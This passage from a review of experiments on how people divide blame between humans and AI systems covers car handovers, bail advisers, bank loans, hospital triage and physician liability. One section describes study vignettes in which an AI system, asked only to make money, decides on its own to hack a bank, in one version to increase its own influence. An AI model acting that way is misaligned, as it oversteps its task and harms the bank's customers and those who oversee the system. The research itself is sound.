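The opposing view is that because a machine cannot answer for harm, people concentrate the blame on the humans involved. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the system and the companies that built it.

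One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. A faulty part caused the autopilot to disconnect, and the pilots then made a series of fatal errors. The airline was already replacing this part on its other aircraft. Yet in her account, the public and the official report focused on the pilots and treated the faulty part as secondary. She thinks designers and manufacturers often have at least as much control over an automated system as its operator does.

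An example like this cannot show that the blame was misplaced, since the pilots did make mistakes. It also cannot separate ordinary people's intuitions from companies' efforts to protect themselves. For that, researchers needed experiments in which nobody had anything to gain and the human and the machine made comparable errors.

### When a human and a machine share the driving

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) published five such experiments in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In their stories, a car has a main driver and a backup driver who can override the main one. Either driver can be a human or a machine. The car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the backup driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the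 backup driver does nothing. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on scales from 0 to 100.

When only the backup driver made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver. In the first experiment, with 786 participants, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

When both drivers made a mistake, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine. The gap appeared because participants blamed a machine less when it had a human partner. A machine acting as the main driver scored 68.0 with a machine backup but 57.2 with a human backup, although it did the same thing in both stories. In the second experiment, a fully automated car scored 75.6, while a machine whose human backup also failed to act scored 59.5.

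The gap varied widely between experiments. It was about 17 points in the first two, 4 points in a version where the car had to hit either one person or five, and 11 points when the researchers presented the story as a realistic newspaper article. In the last experiment, with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was only 2.6 points. This was still statistically reliable, and the human received more blame in 82% of the demographic groups examined. But the difference is too small to support the claim that the human takes the blame for everything, and the machine also received substantial blame in all these experiments.

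Awad and colleagues worried more about car makers' incentives than about drivers. If juries blame the machine less whenever a human also made a mistake, manufacturers may have too little reason to make shared-control cars safer. The researchers collected the data for their first two experiments in 2017, when few people had experience with such cars.

### Fault after a machine hands over control

Avery (2021), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, tested Elish's idea in a situation that puts the human at a disadvantage. An AI system drives until it meets something it cannot handle, then tells the human to take over. By then the human may have stopped paying attention, fallen out of practice, or come to rely too much on the system.

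Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read 16 accident reports with a handover of this kind. The reports varied in how often the human normally drove, how difficult the situation was and how soon after the handover the crash happened. Participants answered "Who is at fault?" on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) through 50 (both equally) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average answer was 12.5 overall and below 28 for every report, even those in which the human had very little time.

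Participants might have seen no point in blaming software. Avery therefore replaced the AI at the top of the scale with its developers for another 30 participants and with the company that created it for 30 more. The average was 12.5 with the developers and 15.4 with the company. Whether the question was about fault, blame, cause or legal liability also made no reliable difference in a further group of 35.

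The car experiments did not include a human handing the wheel to another human, so they can't rule out that participants blamed whoever was driving when the car crashed, whether or not the previous driver was a machine. Avery's second experiment includes this comparison, in a story about bail.

The 130 participants read about a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery. An adviser recommends bail of $40,000 instead of a more usual $5,000, and the judge agrees. The man cannot pay and spends significant time in jail before the charges are dropped. Researchers later find that racial bias may have influenced the decision. Half of the participants read that the adviser was an AI system, and half that it was a human expert. In both versions, the adviser had an excellent record. The judge had to review every case and was ultimately responsible, but judges in the story rarely departed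 from the recommendations.

On a scale where 0 means that the judge was definitely at fault, the average rating was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI system and 46.8 when the adviser was human (d = 0.41). Participants divided the fault about equally between the two humans but put more of it on the judge who followed an AI system. The 9-point difference is the part of the result due to the AI, and it is much smaller than the 37 points between the car drivers' average and an equal split.

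Avery also asked participants whether each party had the moral capacity the task required. The judge scored 63 out of 100, the human expert 50 and the AI system 18. Across all three, higher scores went with more fault. Avery concludes that people look for the nearest party who can do wrong in a moral sense, and that an AI system hardly qualifies. Elish thinks blaming the operator protects the system, but Avery's participants had no obvious reason to protect a bail-setting algorithm.

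In a last experiment with 80 people, half also read about research on why handovers make it hard for humans to perform well. Their average was 49.4, almost an equal split, compared with 38.3 for the others. The explanation stated plainly that a handover sets the human up to fail, which came close to telling them what to conclude. Still, the result suggests that some people blame the operator because they overestimate what the operator could have done.

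### Human and AI teams at a bank

The most recent evidence for the crumple zone view comes from a setting very close to the loan case. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. In every story, a bank employee handles loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants never learn which of the two was at fault.

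Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the human employee and the teammate. Some judged an employee in the story, and others imagined being the employee. The table shows the average share of responsibility that participants gave the employee.

| Experiment and mistake | Who the employee is | Paired with a colleague | Paired with an AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
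| 1: Discrimination | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: Falsified client finances | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| 2: Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3: Excessive loans | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4: Discrimination | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| 4: Discrimination | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

(For the falsified finances, the paper also gives an average of 65.6 and a difference of about 14 points. The lower average is the one that fits the paper's figure for the experiment as a whole.)

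In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system, whether the mistake was serious or trivial. But they still assigned the AI about a third of the responsibility even where the employee's average share was largest, and slightly more than half in the first experiment.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. People think an AI system works within limits set by others, so they treat the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second experiment, participants also rated how autonomous the two teammates were. The researchers used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through another factor. The presence of an AI system raised the employee's share by 12.2 points on average. Perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of those points, or about 44%,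 and other factors accounted for the remaining 6.8.

Mind perception did not explain the effect. Participants thought the AI system was less able than the colleague to plan, remember, understand feelings and tell right from wrong, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found at most a weak link between how human-like jurors considered AI systems and how much fault they assigned them. Avery's results on moral capacity suggest otherwise, although Avery asked about a specific task rather than mental abilities in general.

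The evidence about autonomy is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Nyilasy and colleagues varied whether the teammate was an AI system but not how autonomous it was, and participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Some may have decided that the human was responsible and then rated the human as more autonomous to match. The researchers also did not preregister any of the four experiments. The effect appeared in all four, which makes a chance result unlikely, but preregistration would have shown that they chose the measures and analyses in advance.

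The finding that people take more responsibility themselves seems to contradict Dong and Bocian, whose participants used AI as an excuse, but the two can be reconciled because they compare different things. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants who worked with an AI system were still easier on themselves than on others, giving themselves 55.6 points and another employee in the same position 64.1. They were about equally easy on themselves when the teammate was human, so the AI system was no better an excuse than a human colleague.

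### Why the results differ

Whether an AI system relieves people of blame depends first on what it is compared with. Suppose observers would give the officer 70 points of blame for acting alone, 60 for acting with an AI system and 50 for acting with a colleague. A researcher who compared the AI version with the officer acting alone would correctly report that AI relieves people of blame, and one who compared it with the colleague version would correctly report that AI concentrates blame on them.

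These numbers are invented, but the studies fit the pattern. McManus and colleagues found that people were blamed less when they used a machine than when they acted in person. Avery's bail experiment and Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, and found that people were held more responsible when their partner was an AI. Bartling and Fischbacher's money game included all three arrangements, with a die as the machine. Dictators were blamed less for using the die than for acting in person, but more than for using a human intermediary.

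The rating scale can also produce a difference. On Nyilasy and colleagues' slider, any responsibility that the teammate loses automatically goes to the employee. The next example, also invented, shows what could happen if participants judged each teammate separately and then had to express those judgments as shares.

| Team | Blame for the officer | Blame for the teammate | Officer's share of the total |
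|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and colleague | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| Officer and AI system | 60 | 30 | 67% |

The officer's share rises by 12 points, about as much as in the experiments, even though people blame the officer exactly as much as before. The slider results therefore show that people hold an AI system less responsible than a human colleague, but not that they blame the human more in absolute terms. Avery's scale has the same limitation. Awad and colleagues avoided it by using separate ratings, and their main finding was that people blamed the machine less when it had a human partner.

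Results also depend on whether participants can blame the AI system, and on what they mean if they do. When the AI system was not on the list, Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had to give someone else a larger share of the blame, so a study that offers only human targets can make people look more ready to blame humans than they are. Awad and colleagues point out that people may blame a machine only as a cause, as they might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes, without thinking it deserves punishment. Others may mean the company that made the machine. In Awad and colleagues' experiments, the car and its manufacturer received similar ratings.

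Finally, the stories differ in how clearly they show who made the mistake. In the bank audit, participants aren't told, so they have to rely on general ideas about humans and machines, including how much autonomy the AI has and whether the human was supposed to approve or monitor its work. They need these ideas less when they know who made the mistake.

### Blame for whoever broke the rule

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) tested how people assign blame when the facts are clear. Their three experiments, with 628 participants, used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently, and the researchers varied which of them violated a norm. Participants blamed an agent that violated a norm more than one that did not, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. In the third experiment, the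 more blame the human received, the less the machine did, and vice versa.

This suggests a way to reconcile the two views. People may first ask who broke a rule, and consider what kind of agent each party is only when the answer doesn't settle who is to blame. Awad and colleagues' results fit this well. Whether the driver was human made no reliable difference when only one driver made a mistake, but it did when both made one. Nyilasy and colleagues' results also fit, since their participants did not know who had made the mistake.

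Other findings fit less well. Franklin and colleagues' participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers even though both made a mistake. Avery's participants knew that the adviser had recommended the high bail and that the judge had approved it, yet they divided the fault differently when the adviser was an AI system. One possible reason is that people apply different rules to humans and machines. They may expect a self-driving car to avoid mistakes they would forgive in a person, and expect a judge to check an algorithm's advice more carefully than an expert colleague's.

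The agents in Meier and colleagues' stories also acted independently, unlike an officer who signs. Suppose an audit of the wrongly refused loan shows that the AI system misread the applicant's income. If the officer's only task was to pass the result on, the error was the system's, and people should mainly blame the system or the company behind it. If the officer was supposed to check the income, the officer broke a rule too. The bank can therefore change who looks guilty by rewriting the officer's job description, even if it gives the officer no more time to read the file.

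## How blame divides when a person gives the instruction and an AI acts

Suppose a bank officer gives an order to an AI system that handles whole applications. The officer types either "refuse this applicant" or "keep our losses down this quarter", and either way the system turns away someone who qualifies. The causal distance is the same in both cases, because only the system is between the officer and the refusal. If distance decides how much blame the officer gets, the officer should get about the same amount for both instructions. If people care more about who made the harmful choice, the officer should get much less for the second, because the system chose whom to refuse.

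### An AI system that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado tested such a difference in five studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, which costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI system on separate scales from 0 to 100.

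In the first study, 50 participants rated the AI system's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. Of their explanations, 26% referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm.

The AI system also acted last, which could by itself have led people to blame it more. The second study, with about 160 participants, therefore always had the AI system act last and varied how much it decided.

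| What Brown tells the AI system | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the means | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking the bank | Brown | Brown | 87 | 47 |
| To make money | Brown | The AI system | 50 | 74 |
| That he has political plans and needs funds | The AI system | The AI system | 49 | 73 |

In the last version, Brown talks about his plans but gives no instruction. The system concludes that money would increase its own influence and targets the bank.

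Brown's place in the chain was the same in the first two versions, but his blame dropped by 37 points. His rating for causal responsibility also fell, from 82 when he ordered the hack to 51 when he only asked for money, while the AI system's rose from 62 to 80. So when the AI system was following an order, participants did not see it as the main cause, even though it acted last. In the hired-attacker study, by contrast, participants generally saw the man who carried out the attack as more of a cause than the man who ordered it.

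The second and third versions produced almost identical ratings, so whether Brown asked for money or only mentioned that he needed some made no measurable difference to his blame. An average of 49 seems high for a man who only talked, although participants disagreed widely (standard deviation 35). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may assume humans keep ultimate control over AI systems, but they did not ask participants about control.

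### Swapping the roles

The third study reversed the roles for another 160 participants. An AI system tells Brown to make money, either by hacking the bank or by whatever means he likes, and Brown does the hacking himself. The table compares these results with those from the matching versions in the second study.

| | The instruction is to hack the bank | The instruction is only to make money |
|---|---|---|
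| Brown instructs, the AI system hacks | Brown 87, AI system 47 | Brown 50, AI system 74 |
| The AI system instructs, Brown hacks | Brown 87, AI system 57 | Brown 94, AI system 26 |

When the instruction was to hack the bank, participants gave Brown, the human, a blame rating of 87 whether he gave the order or followed it. An AI system that followed the same order got 47. When the instruction was only to make money, participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI.

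The table also shows that an AI system that hacked the bank under orders got 27 points less blame than one that chose to do so, while for Brown the difference was only 7 points. People apparently think that a human can and should refuse an order, while an AI system mostly does as it is told. Part of the contrast may come from the scale, because Brown's ratings were already close to the maximum and had little room to rise.

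In the bottom right cell of the table, Brown decides to hack the bank and does it himself after only a vague suggestion, and he scores 94. He scores 87 when he orders an AI system to do it. If that comparison is fair, using an AI system lowers his score by only about 7 points.

These comparisons are between two studies with separately recruited participants. The second group was about seven years older on average, and the stories were worded differently. Brown is a "malicious user" when he orders the hack but a "citizen" when he obeys, and the AI system that orders it is "rogue". These differences might account for a gap of 7 points, but probably not for gaps of 30 or 40.

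People do not always blame humans more than machines for the same act. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2025 study by Qiao and colleagues, set in mental health care, in which participants gave humans and AI systems fairly similar ratings for cause and blame.

### Adding the developer

In the fourth study, participants learned what the company that built the AI system had done wrong. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the company had found during testing that the system could plan attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where Brown only asks for money, the company had skipped security tests that might have revealed the problem.

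| Story | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack, developer not mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| Brown orders the hack, developer included | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money, developer not mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| Brown asks for money, developer included | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants judged the developer highly responsible, even though it acted long before the hack. Its causal ratings were 78 and 82, well above the AI system's 54 when Brown ordered the hack and at least level with the AI system's 73 when he did not. When Brown ordered the hack, participants also thought the developer could foresee the harm better than he could (81 against 71). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a developer to know what its product can do. An instigator may not know whether the instruction will work.

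Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI system. The figures support a weaker claim, that adding the developer may have slightly reduced the blame on both Brown and the AI system. Brown's blame fell only in the version where he had asked for money, by 13 points. The AI system's blame fell by 5 points in that version, which could be chance, but a direct test found no reliable difference between the two drops.

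The new story also left out Brown's wish to fund a political campaign, a motive that may have made him look more selfish. The first study left this out too, and Brown got 45 there, so removing the motive might account for some of the drop. In the new story, Brown also leaves the AI system running while he goes grocery shopping, although the developer expects users to supervise it. His blame fell even though this change should have raised it.

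Carro and Lagnado present the developer's high ratings as evidence against the responsibility gap. But the developer did something wrong in both stories, so a person or company was always at fault. A harder test would feature a developer who ran every reasonable check and still failed to predict the hack, though it still would not show whether the blame was deserved.

### Splitting the AI system in two

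In the fifth study, the AI system had two parts. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the hack, and an "agentic tool" broke into the accounts and moved the money. Participants rated the two parts separately.

When Brown ordered the hack, participants blamed the language model and the tool about equally, rating them 48 and 50, and gave Brown 93. When he only asked for money, they gave the tool 79 and the language model 70, a modest but statistically reliable difference. They also rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model.

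This result is hard to explain by autonomy alone. Participants blamed the tool more than the language model, even though the model had turned an innocent request into a plan to rob a bank and directed the tool to carry it out. The tool was closer to the harm, and people often blame the executor more when both parties are human. Distance may therefore matter more when the parties are of the same kind than when one is a person and the other a machine. However, in the story, the tool acted "autonomously", which could have led some participants to think it had made the choice.

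Splitting the AI system into parts lowered Brown's blame in the asking version from 50 to 28. Carro and Lagnado think participants spread responsibility over more parties and left less for him, even though the separate scales did not require it. If so, an account of a wrongful refusal that names each piece of the bank's software might make an officer look less guilty than one that mentions only "the AI system". This would apply only to an officer who gave a harmless instruction, since the split did not lower Brown's blame when he had ordered the crime.

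Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI system into a language model and a tool made it seem less of a cause, lowering its rating from 80 to 69. They describe 69 as the average for the two parts, but it is the language model's rating alone. The tool was rated 78, almost the same as the undivided system, so the average is about 74 and the drop is smaller than they report.

### Autonomy and intention change together

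Carro and Lagnado favour autonomy as the explanation. In their view, an AI system that carries out an order works as a reliable mechanism, so the person who gave the order remains the main cause of the harm. An AI system that chooses the means is more like an independent agent, which weakens the connection between the person and the harm. Carro and Lagnado relate this to Alicke's account of blame as a judgment about control.

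The main comparison cannot establish that people blame Brown less because the AI system is free to choose the means, since his intent and foresight also change. He wants the bank hacked in the first version, where he chooses the means, but asks for something innocent in the second, where the AI system chooses. Participants rated his foresight at 81 in the first version and 42 in the second. People might also blame him less in the second version because he meant no harm or because he foresaw less.

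To separate autonomy from intention, a study would need all four combinations below. Carro and Lagnado tested two of them.

| | Brown dictates the means | The AI system chooses the means |
|---|---|---|
| Brown wants the customers' money stolen | He orders a hack (blame 87) | He says, "Take these customers' money, I don't care how" (not tested) |
| Brown does not want it stolen | He dictates steps that he wrongly believes will move his own savings (not tested) | He asks for money (blame 50) |

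In the top right cell, Brown intends harm but the AI system works out the method. If the system's freedom is what reduces Brown's blame, he should get about 50 there. If his intention matters more, he should get about 87. In the bottom left cell, Brown controls every step but means no harm, so the first explanation predicts about 87 and the second about 50.

The existing results tentatively suggest that Brown's blame depended more on his intentions than on the AI system's autonomy. Between the second and third versions of the story, the AI system became still more autonomous while Brown's intentions stayed innocent, and his blame did not change. Autonomy could still explain this if it stops mattering once a machine can choose its own means. The role swap also favors intention, because the human executor could have refused in either version. An AI system that instructed Brown got 31 points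 less blame when its instruction was innocent, similar to Brown's 37-point drop when he was the instructor.

The evidence that autonomy affects blame is stronger for executors. Both the human and the AI system followed an order to hack the same bank, so the instructor's wishes cannot explain why the human got 87 for blame and the AI system got 47. A reasonable guess is that the instructor's blame depends mainly on what the instructor wanted, and the executor's mainly on how free the executor was. The hired-attacker study also fits this guess. The man who ordered the attack got 83, close to Brown's 87, while the man who carried it out got 91, nearly twice the AI system's score. The match is only suggestive because the stories involve very different crimes, but it implies that replacing a human executor with an AI system reduces the executor's blame without adding much to the instructor's.

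Whether the harm would have happened anyway explains less about how participants divided blame. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. When Brown ordered the hack, they rated this 24 without him and 22 without the AI system, so both seemed about equally necessary. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give them nearly equal responsibility, yet Brown got 40 points more blame. When the fourth study added a developer who had released a dangerous product, participants blamed Brown exactly as harshly as before, even though they thought the losses would have been much more likely without him (59), perhaps because somebody else could have misused the system.

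### Punishment with real money

Economists have also compared machines with people as delegates, in experiments where judging someone changes how much that person earns.

In 2019, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl ran an early experiment of this kind with 149 participants at a German university, reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022). Each participant solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards a third person's pay. Depending on the group, the delegate was another participant or an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the participants did. One answer, picked at random, decided whether the third person got the money. The third person could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth four euros, but could not change the delegate's.

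The table shows the average adjustment when the answer was wrong.

| Group | The chooser's own answer was wrong | The delegate's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate is a person | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Delegate is an algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 |

All four averages are positive, so people on average rewarded the chooser even after a failure. They were more generous when an algorithm had failed than when the chooser had failed (p = 0.041). With a human delegate, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people escape punishment where human delegates would not.

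That conclusion requires a difference between the two groups, which the paper doesn't test. The advantage of delegating was 4.43 units with an algorithm and 0.97 with a person, a gap of 3.46 units. By a calculation from the reported p-values, a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the kind of delegate made no difference. The gap is also small in money terms, at about 35 cents.

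Two of the three researchers, Gogoll and Uhl, had earlier found something closer to the opposite. In their 2018 experiment, cited in *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), people gave smaller rewards for delegating when the delegate was a machine. The Zurich money game also suggests that machines are not the better shield, since a die protected the dictator only about half as well as a human did. But receivers in Zurich could punish the human delegate instead of the dictator, whereas in the German experiment nobody could punish the human delegate, who had only got a puzzle wrong.

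A more recent punishment experiment, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra's *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), tested advice rather than delegation. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a climate charity got 40. Some first read advice, from a person or from the language model GPT-4, to choose either the selfish or the generous option. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish each choice, and every point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

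| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| A person recommended the selfish option | 4.35 |
| GPT-4 recommended the selfish option | 4.33 |
| A person recommended the generous option | 6.21 |
| GPT-4 recommended the generous option | 6.03 |

Selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, regardless of who gave it. Any difference between the two sources of selfish advice is probably no more than about a third of a point on a scale of 20, a more precise estimate than a small study could provide. Ignoring generous advice made punishment harsher, again regardless of the source.

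The same evaluators did treat the two advisers differently when they rated responsibility. On a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser), the average after selfish advice was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for GPT-4. The difference is reliable but tiny, and the scale meant that assigning more responsibility to one party left less for the other. Leib and colleagues note that the punishment question, by contrast, was only about the decision-maker. Each evaluator also judged every combination of advice and behaviour, and someone who sees the human and AI cases together may deliberately treat them alike. People who saw only one case, like the readers who judged company X alone, might have reacted differently.

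Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, had a principal reward or penalise an agent who either made an investment or left it to an algorithm. In both cases, the result of the investment strongly influenced the principal's judgment. An agent who leaves the choice to an algorithm therefore still risks a penalty for bad luck, much as the Zurich dictators did when the die roll produced the unfair division.

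*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) uses a setting closer to the loan case, a version of the trust game in which one player hands over money and the other decides whether to pay some back. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision to lend, and the drop was larger when the delegate was an algorithm than when it was a person. Borrowers explained that the lender seemed to have made little effort or had little involvement. The lender had done them a favour, so the result concerns credit rather than blame. It resembles Coffman's finding that an intermediary also reduces rewards. In the German experiment, by contrast, people rewarded success about equally whether the chooser or the algorithm had produced it.

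The money experiments do not show that a machine protects people from punishment better than a human does. The only direct evidence that it does is weak, and the most precise comparison found no difference, though it tested advice. A bank that gives a decision to an algorithm may also lose some goodwill when the decision is kind.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies independently varies the kind of intermediary, the length of the chain and the instructor's intention. A single experiment could do so with the loan case. The officer's instruction would pass through either colleagues or AI systems, with either one or three in the chain. The officer would want either to have a qualified applicant turned away or only to clear a backlog. Combining these options gives eight versions. A ninth, in which the officer turns the applicant away without an intermediary,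 would show whether using one lowers blame at all.

In every version, the last intermediary should decide how to carry out the instruction, so that an officer with bad intentions leaves the intermediary as much discretion as an officer with good intentions does. The odds that a qualified applicant will be refused should also be the same in every version, and participants should be told that the officer knows them. The officer with the backlog would then be knowingly accepting a risk. Each participant would read one version and rate each party on a separate scale.

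The explanations make different predictions about the officer's blame.

| What matters most | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Distance itself | Blame is lower with three intermediaries than with one, whether they are people or AI systems |
| Foresight | Blame is about the same in all eight versions, because the odds are the same |
| Intention | Blame is much lower when the officer only wants to clear the backlog, and the other changes matter little |
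| The intermediary's autonomy | Blame is lower when the intermediaries are colleagues than when they are AI systems |

The experiment would have to be large, because earlier studies found only a small effect of chain length once they controlled for other factors. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% threshold, a comparison between two halves of the sample needs about

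N = 4 × (2.8 / d)²

participants in total. With a d of 0.2, that is 4 × 196 = 784 people, or 98 for each of the eight versions. Finding out whether extra steps matter more when they are people than when they are machines takes four times as many. For a difference of 0.2 between the two effects, the total is 3,136. Carro and Lagnado had between about 50 and 85 people in each version, enough for the 40-point gaps they found but too few for an effect this small.

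## How blame divides when an AI recommends and a person approves or monitors

Henry Brown acted before the AI system that robbed a bank for him. Banks and hospitals can reverse that order by having an AI system recommend something and a person approve it or watch for mistakes. Observers who judge by causal distance are likely to blame an officer who signs a refusal more than one who monitors the system and fails to stop it, while those who judge by who could have prevented the harm are likely to blame the two about equally.

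### Authorizing, monitoring or having no control

Ritsaart Reimann and Markus Kneer compared these arrangements in two experiments with 780 people (*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract in the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts*). They used the example of the AI triage tool whose mistake leads to a patient's death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

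In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, with the nurse in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop.

Participants judged the nurse who authorized the decision and the nurse who monitored the system similarly, but they judged both very differently from the nurse who had no control (d above 1.39, a very large effect). Ratings of the IT staff and the board also depended on whether the nurse had any control (d above 0.73). Ratings of the AI system were effectively the same in all three versions.

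The abstract reports the size of these gaps but not their direction. The nurse with no control presumably got the lowest rating, since Reimann and Kneer conclude that closeness to the operation matters to observers. If so, the blame this nurse escaped did not shift to the AI system. It may have shifted to the IT staff and the board, but the abstract doesn't report whether their ratings rose when the nurse had no control.

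With about 87 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.4 between authorizing and monitoring. The second experiment was twice as large and showed the same general pattern, but it could still have missed a difference below 0.3. People may therefore judge a nurse who monitors slightly more leniently than one who authorizes, but this difference would be far smaller than the effect of having no control.

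Malle and colleagues' path model explains this better than distance does, since both nurses were supposed to catch the mistake and could have. But people who read about only one patient may underestimate how hard monitoring is. An officer who watches a system handle hundreds of loan applications is less likely to notice a particular mistake than one who signs each refusal.

### When the system itself is badly designed

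The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the design, using two requirements for "meaningful human control" that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. Tracking requires the system to respond reliably to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive. A lending system would fail this requirement if it refused people because of their postcode when the bank cared only about their ability to repay. Tracing requires at least one person who can be linked to the system's behaviour to understand its abilities, limits and likely effects. The lending system would fail this requirement if nobody at the bank understood how it worked.

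Whether the hospital's system met these requirements had no measurable effect on ratings of the nurse or the AI system, but it did affect ratings of the IT staff and the board. Reimann and Kneer conclude that design failures shift blame up the chain of decision-makers. They call the effect pronounced, but it explained only about 2% of the variation left after accounting for other factors in ratings of the IT staff (d of roughly 0.3) and 3% for the board (d of roughly 0.4). Giving the nurse control had a far larger effect.

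Poor design therefore seems to increase the blame on those higher up without reducing the blame on the nurse. This could be fair if the nurse had enough time and information to spot the mistake anyway, but it is harder to defend if the design caused the nurse to miss it. Both experiments used the same hospital story, so the result may not hold in other settings. Reimann and Kneer have since extended the work to other scenarios and forms of control, with 3,700 participants in total.

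An option to intervene can attract blame even when nobody could have used it. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, report four experiments on machines that let a person take over. People like having this option, but observers who knew about it held the person more responsible for the machine's mistakes, even if the person had no time or ability to take control. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give such a person a score of 0. (Overseers may not see themselves as observers do: Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t blame me*, found that those who were limited to a single action felt less responsible.)

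### Physicians who accept or reject advice

In these studies, the person never contradicts the AI system, but professionals who use one can also reject its advice and be wrong. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned that the law might discourage physicians from following unusual AI advice. Malpractice law favours standard care, so a physician who departed from it on the advice of an AI system would take a legal risk.

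Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this prediction in March 2020, using the scholars' own example. A physician treats a woman with ovarian cancer in a hospital that routinely uses an AI system to recommend doses. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The physician gives either the recommended dose or the other one, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning a lower risk of liability.

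In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with new American participants and members of the German public. They also recruited physicians at four German university hospitals in 2023 and 2024, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

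The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI recommended the other | Unusual dose, AI recommended it | Unusual dose, AI recommended the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
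| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, a physician's rating rose by 1.22 points when the AI system had recommended the dose the patient received, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, whatever the system had recommended. Agreeing with the system therefore helped a physician's rating more than following standard care did. When the system recommended the unusual dose, a physician who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose was rated about half a point lower than one who accepted it. Price, Gerke and Cohen's reasoning had suggested the reverse.

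This pattern probably didn't come from two groups of participants, one caring only about standard care and the other only about the AI system. Two such groups would have produced two clusters of ratings in each version, but Tobia and colleagues found one. Most participants (77%) also said both factors mattered at least moderately to them.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American result as a replication, and the pattern is the same. But the effect of the AI system's support was 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of its size in 2020, and the effect of standard care was 0.29. The researchers do not discuss the drop. Changing attitudes to AI could explain some of it, as could differences between the two surveys.

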